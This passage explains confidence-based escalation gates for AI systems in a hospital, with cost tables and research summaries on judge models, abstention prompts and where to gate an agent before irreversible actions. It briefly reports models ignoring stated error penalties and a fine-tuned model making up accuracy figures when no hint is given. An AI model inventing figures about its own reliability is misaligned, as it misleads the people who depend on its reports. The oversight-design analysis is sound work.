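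Suppose a frontier model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 80 wrong. A second model answers them too, and the gate escalates the question whenever the two disagree. The second model is either another frontier model with the same 8% error rate or an open model that is wrong 34% of the time, the average in Hossain and colleagues' tests. As before, an error costs 100 and a check costs 5.

| Policy | Errors caught | Errors sent | Needless checks | Total cost |
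|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Second frontier model | 32 | 48 | 32 | 5,120 |
| Small open model | 44 | 36 | 304 | 5,340 |
| Check everything | 80 | 0 | 920 | 5,000 |

The frontier checker repeats 60% of the first model's errors. The open model repeats 45%, but it also challenges a third of the right answers. At these costs, both gates are slightly worse than having a person check every case, because just over 5% of the answers they send are still wrong. A trained predictor could do better, since its training records include some errors that it would otherwise have accepted. The operator has to test it on wrong answers to measure how much better it does.

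Adding weak judges to a panel can make its errors more independent, but this does not always improve its decisions. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second set of cases, about the safety of responses, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

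### Checks that do not use a model

The most direct way to avoid shared errors is to use a check that doesn't depend on a language model's knowledge. For example, a system can run a program against tests, compare a dose with the maximum in a drug reference, or use ordinary code to recalculate the dose from the patient's weight. These checks have their own faults, such as an outdated table or a missing test, but those faults have little to do with what a model learned in training.

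Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are wrong and the predictor passes 10 of the wrong ones. A dose-range rule that catches half of all wrong orders, whether or not the predictor passes them, would catch 5 of those 10. A second language model might catch fewer, because one model is more likely to miss errors that another has missed.

The rule must take its inputs from the patient's record, not from the model. Otherwise, if the model misreads the patient's weight, both the order and the check will use the wrong number. Rules also miss problems that nobody foresaw, such as a dose within the permitted range that is wrong for a patient with poor kidney function.

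Some of these checks are limited by the resources they need. Campos and colleagues point out that running tests requires a suitable environment and a set of tests, and they see predictors that need fewer resources as a way to decide which programs to test. Such a predictor still has to avoid passing bad programs, but the operator gets a reliable grade for every program it sends for testing. Testing a random sample of the rest would show how often it passes a bad program.

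Some judgments can't be checked against a database, such as whether a patient's chest pain can wait until Monday or whether a discharge letter stresses the right risks. The hospital can still use rules to check the parts it can verify, such as doses, dates and known drug interactions. For the rest, it can have a person review every answer, limit the system to lower-stakes questions, or accept an error rate it has measured on hand-graded cases.

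Premise 4 is therefore strongest for code, calculations and facts in a reference table, where grading is cheap and a check can be independent of any model. It is much weaker for open-ended advice, where the operator has to pay people to grade the training and test cases, and the predictor will probably still share some of the model's mistakes.

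## Who applies the threshold, and how two sources can be combined

After choosing a confidence source, a hospital must choose what acts on the score. In the gates described so far, ordinary software compares the score with the threshold and either sends the order or calls the pharmacist. The hospital could instead explain the stakes in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer or abstain. This choice is separate from the choice of source, since software can apply a threshold to the model's own stated confidence, and a model can receive an outside predictor's score and choose what to do with it.

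Letting the model decide whether to abstain requires no labelled cases, and the model can respond to things that no rule lists, such as a note that the patient flies abroad tonight and can't wait for a pharmacist. But this works only if the model abstains more often when its confidence is low and requires more confidence when errors would be more harmful.

### Models told what an error costs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They told each model that it would gain one point for a right answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and get nothing for abstaining, and they asked it for a confidence score. Under the threshold rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 99% for a penalty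 of 100.

The models abstained about equally often across that whole range, even on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain when this confidence was too low, but it made almost no difference.

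Wang and colleagues got better scores from the same stated confidence when they applied the threshold themselves. They did this for penalties of 10 and above, dividing each score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties. On HLE, the average score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 for GPT-5-nano and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash, and it rose for the other eight models too. But none of the ten reached zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Gemini's average stated confidence was 89%, so many of its wrong answers still passed the threshold.

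Wu and colleagues found the same limit with their Behavioral Alignment Score, where zero is also the score for never using an answer. All twelve of their models scored below zero on short factual questions, while the frontier and large models scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions. Applying the threshold outside the model makes better use of its confidence score, but it can't make that score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

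The wording of the prompt may explain part of the models' reluctance to abstain. Both versions included the instruction "Provide your best answer", and the first mentioned abstention only in the scoring rule. Neither included the threshold, so the model had to work it out from the penalty.

### Evidence that confidence affects abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from recalibrated token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about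 77%.

GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold strictly, though. According to the fitted curve, it would abstain on about 29% of questions where its confidence was 95%, and answer about 21% of those where it was 50%. This filtered out wrong answers poorly. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, the same token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held here, and the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a rule that kept the most confident 43% of answers would have been right on about 94% of them.

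Part of that gap may come from the instructions. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so GPT-4o may have abstained for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They calculated the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that difference. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

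The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of the abstain option. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose "abstain", which would change the abstention rate even if it were unrelated to correctness. Gemma's accuracy also suggests this. It was 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them, so the extra abstentions removed right answers at almost as high a rate as wrong ones.

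In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, such as 80%. Raising the threshold made all four models abstain more, but none applied it exactly. The curve fitted to GPT-4o implies that, at a threshold of 95%, the model would withhold about 60% of the answers it was completely confident in and still give about 17% of those it was 80% confident in. The instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best.

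### When stated costs make a difference

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) helps to explain why these results differ. In the study, eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. The prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score had been approved. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

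When no costs were stated, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that rate at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half its predictions even with a perfect hint. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

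| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did little for Qwen unless it also reasoned at length before choosing. Fine-tuning it on examples that spelled out the arithmetic worked best. Qwen then chose correctly essentially every time, including on a kind of task it had not trained on. But without the hint, it made up accuracy figures and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

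GPT-5-mini also took part in the HLE experiment, where stating the penalty had almost no effect. The results probably differ mainly because the loan prompts supplied the chance of being right, so the model only had to combine two given numbers. On HLE, it had to estimate its own chance, turn the penalty into a threshold and compare the two while trying to answer a hard question. The findings are consistent if a model's confidence influences abstention, but only loosely, and models rarely convert a stated penalty into the right threshold unless they are given the figures and room to calculate.

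That weakens the case for letting the model apply the threshold. If the operator has a score and the costs as numbers, one line of code can compare them without errors, and Qwen needed special training to match it. The model's judgement is more useful where nobody has put the costs into numbers, as with the patient who flies tonight.

Prompts can still help considerably. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for a confidence score, told them they would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and gave them five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers it gave fell from 53% to 36%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56%. When a model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway, and most of these guesses were wrong.

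They also compared the prompt with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered the same number of questions. The table gives the error rate among those answers.

| Model | Model chooses, with the I-CALM prompt | External threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.5% | 57.1% |

For two of the three models, the prompt did at least as well as the external rule. A simpler prompt, which told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, had a much less predictable effect. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, but Llama answered only 0.2%.

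Even with the better prompt, the models did not maximise the payoffs. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats the 0.4 for abstaining only when p is above 0.7. GPT-5 mini's choices would have earned about 0.34 per question, much better than the −0.05 with a plain prompt but less than the 0.40 for abstaining every time. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.994, the error rate barely changed (41.8% and 42.5%, apparently without the five principles). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the error rate to 28.5%. At that reward abstaining is always the better choice, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. An operator who wants more abstention from a prompt should therefore raise the reward for abstaining rather than the penalty for errors, and then measure the result, because the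 numbers in the prompt don't set the threshold.

A hospital that lets the model decide when to abstain also gets a new abstention rule whenever it changes models. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave recent Qwen, Gemini and GPT models 50 synthetic patient cases, each at four levels of completeness. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose differently. With all the evidence available, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more information in half of them.

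It is safer to let the model withhold an output but not release one by itself. The software escalates the case if the model abstains, and otherwise still checks a score before anything reaches the ward. The model can then abstain for reasons that nobody anticipated, but it can't override the score check.

### Four ways to use two scores

A hospital with both the model's own confidence and an independent predictor can use either score alone, let either one block an answer, or train a rule that combines them. Two tests don't always draw on two sources, however. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that passes questions from a small model to a larger one and then to a person. The small model's answer goes out only if its confidence is high enough and the uncertainty about that confidence is low enough.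 Both numbers come from one curve fitted to one raw score, so the second test is not an independent check on the answer. The design also allows the larger model to score the small model's answer, which adds information from outside the small model.

This comparison of the four designs uses a hypothetical 10,000 orders, of which 500 are wrong. An error costs 100 and an escalation costs 5, and for now we assume the pharmacist resolves every escalated case correctly. Each gate misses 40% of the wrong orders and escalates 10% of the right ones. A single gate therefore sends 200 wrong orders, which cost 20,000. It escalates the other 300 along with 950 right orders, which costs 6,250, for a total of 26,250. Sending every order would cost 50,000, as would escalating every order.

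If either gate can stop an order, and the two gates' misses are independent of each other, as are their false alarms, then 16% of the errors pass both gates. Those 80 errors cost 8,000. Together the gates also stop 19% of the right orders, so the pharmacist receives 420 wrong orders and 1,805 right ones, which costs 11,125. The total cost is 19,125.

| Design | Errors sent | Cases escalated | Total cost |
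|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 200 | 1,250 | 26,250 |
| Independent score only | 200 | 1,250 | 26,250 |
| Either may stop, independent misses | 80 | 2,225 | 19,125 |
| Either may stop, joint miss rate 35% | 175 | 2,130 | 28,150 |
| Learned combination of independent scores | about 69 | about 1,750 | about 15,700 |

The fourth row shows what happens when the gates tend to miss the same errors. With a joint miss rate of 35% and the same false alarms as before, the second gate catches only 25 more errors but stops 855 more correct orders, so the hospital would do better with one gate. Letting either gate stop an order costs 47,500 times the joint miss rate plus 11,525, which is below the single gate's cost of 26,250 only when the joint miss rate is below 31%.

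A joint miss rate of 31% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 between the misses. Among the frontier models that judged pairs of responses, errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two gates' misses were correlated that strongly, the joint miss rate would be about 29% and the second gate would save only about 740. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.56 figure covers all the models' judgements, not just their misses on wrong answers.

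Gates that share misses will probably share false alarms too, which lowers the cost of adding the second gate. If both gates stopped exactly the same correct orders, a joint miss rate of 35% would cost 23,875. The true cost for two similar gates is therefore likely to be between 23,875 and 28,150. To know whether the second gate is worth adding, the hospital has to count shared false alarms as well as shared misses.

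The hospital should also check whether it could get the same benefit by moving the threshold of its existing gate. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, the single gate in the example is too permissive. At its best threshold, it would miss about 22% of the errors, stop about 22% of the right orders and cost about 23,500. Compared with that, the second gate is worth adding only if the joint miss rate is below about 25%.

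The learned combination adds up the evidence from the two scores. The simplest version is a logistic regression, which uses cases with known outcomes to fit a weight for each score and produces a single probability. This helps because two separate gates ignore how far each score is from its threshold. An order that barely passes both gates may be more doubtful than one that narrowly fails the first and easily passes the second. If the scores are independent and follow the same bell curves, the combination costs about 15,700. If they are correlated enough to give the original gates a joint miss rate of 35%, it costs about 23,200, hardly better than one gate at its best threshold.

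However, the learned rule lets high confidence from the model outweigh a low score from the independent predictor. Suppose an update raises the model's own confidence by two standard deviations on every order, right or wrong, and nobody refits the rule. The learned combination of independent scores would then cost about 32,700, which is worse than using the independent score alone. If either score could stop an order by itself, the cost would be about 25,500, because the independent score would still stop every order it stopped before. A hospital that can freeze its model and refit the rule after each change should prefer the learned combination. A hospital whose supplier can change the model without notice is safer letting either score stop an order, or adding to the learned rule a fixed limit below which the independent score always blocks the order.

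These totals exclude the cost of the second predictor. If the hospital trains it on 10,000 answers graded by hand, and grading an answer costs as much as an ordinary check, the hospital spends 50,000 before it starts using the gate. At a saving of 7,125 per 10,000 orders, it recovers this cost after about 70,000 orders.

### What happens to the cases people receive

Assuming that the pharmacist resolves every escalated case correctly favours the designs that escalate most. With independent misses, the second gate sends her another 120 wrong orders and 855 right ones. If she fails to correct 10% of the wrong orders, the saving of 7,125 shrinks by 1,200. If she changes 10% of the right orders into wrong ones, the saving shrinks by 8,550 and becomes a loss. The second kind of error has the larger effect because she receives far more right orders than wrong ones.

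Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied how clinicians respond when a model abstains. Simulations of such systems usually assume that people then decide as they would without AI. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states and gave each nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have several or none. For each cause, the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment.

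The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. In the other six, a random half of them saw the model's prediction for every cause, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid all the wrong predictions and some right ones, which were about 11% of those hidden, so this gate was much better than any real one.

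On the conditions where the model was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss. But when clinicians knew that the model had abstained, they left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in this condition.

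After the three cases without AI, these clinicians had to confirm that an abstention might or might not mean the model suspected the disease. Some may still have taken an abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong, but we can't tell from this study. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the change. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat escalation as a return to ordinary care. The wording of the message may also matter, and Jabbour and colleagues tested only one version.

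The 62% also shows how hard escalated cases can be. If reviewers got 38% of all escalated orders wrong, one gate in the example would cost 73,750, far more than sending everything. A pharmacist checking a routine dose should do much better. The hospital can measure her accuracy on escalated cases by mixing in some whose answers it already knows.

She also has limited time. Say the 10,000 orders arrive over 20 working days and each check takes five minutes. In an eight-hour day she can check 96 orders, or 1,920 over the whole period. The single gate sends her 1,250, so she can check them all. Two independent gates send her 2,225, so about 300 patients are still waiting at the end, and their orders would take her more than three days to check.

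The loss from an escalation then rises above 5, because it includes the harm of the wait to the last patient in the queue. In the example, the second gate stops being worthwhile once the average loss per escalation exceeds about 12. A long queue may also make the pharmacist hurry. The share of orders she receives that are wrong is 24% with one gate, 19% with two, and 15% with two if the joint miss rate is 35%. If five out of six alarms are false, she may start approving orders without reading them properly. The hospital can limit the queue by raising the threshold on orders where an error would do serious harm and lowering it on the rest.

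### When an agent should stop

For a system that answers one question, the gate clearly belongs between the answer and its use. An agent takes many steps, such as reading a record, computing a dose, writing an order and sending it, and could stop at any of them. Lin and colleagues argue that agents tend to make mistakes early and confidently, and that these mistakes tend to be irreversible, so a confidence score at the end comes too late. They suggest asking whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which is a different question from how likely the task is to fail.

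The threshold rule can take this into account. Let k be the share of the loss that a check can still prevent. The check is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × k × L > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d/(kL).

Before the agent sends the order, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.95, as before. If nurses have given half of the wrong doses an hour later, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.90. Once k falls below 0.05, no check is worthwhile, however doubtful the order is. Reviewing the case at that point can't help this patient, though it may help later ones.

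Stopping too early also has a drawback, because the agent may not yet have produced much evidence about whether it will succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice as an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the system estimates the chance that the agent will eventually succeed, then either escalates or lets the agent continue and learns more from the next step. Shaikh proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the best policy is to escalate when the estimate falls below a threshold that changes from step to step. Waiting is useful even if the estimate is as likely to rise as to fall, because the new evidence may make escalation unnecessary.

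In Shaikh's model only the final answer can do harm, so waiting uses only computation. If an agent can do harm partway through, waiting is useful only until that point. Escalating is usually most valuable just before an irreversible step, when the operator has the most evidence it can get while the whole loss is still preventable. Escalating earlier makes sense if it is already clear that the agent will probably fail, because it saves the remaining computation. Shaikh tested this with a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one. Handing over partway through gave better results than waiting for a complete answer with the same amount of computation, and the estimate predicted success better as the small model wrote more. The test used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how much the changing one would add.

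An agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide to when it should stop. Lin and colleagues followed four models over tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task, when an agent is likely to send an order or make a payment.

An operator can often list the irreversible actions in advance, such as sending an order, moving money or deleting a record, and put the gate in the software that carries them out. The operator then doesn't have to rely on the agent to recognise a dangerous step, and the agent can't skip the gate even if it has lost track of what it is doing. The gate can stay open for steps that only gather information.

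Looking something up is often easier than calling a person, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision. When Yang and Wu let Qwen choose which missing fact to see, it then gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases, compared with 57% when it saw a random one. That difference was only borderline significant, and the share of correct diagnoses did not reliably rise. The gate should therefore score the case again after a lookup, because the doubt may remain.

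False stops also accumulate when a task has several gates. If a task has five irreversible steps and each gate independently stops 10% of correct actions, 41% of flawless runs will stop at least once. An operator can reduce this by having the agent draft all five actions and submit them together, so that a single gate scores the whole plan. The pharmacist can then see how the dose, the order and the message to the patient fit together before any of them takes effect.
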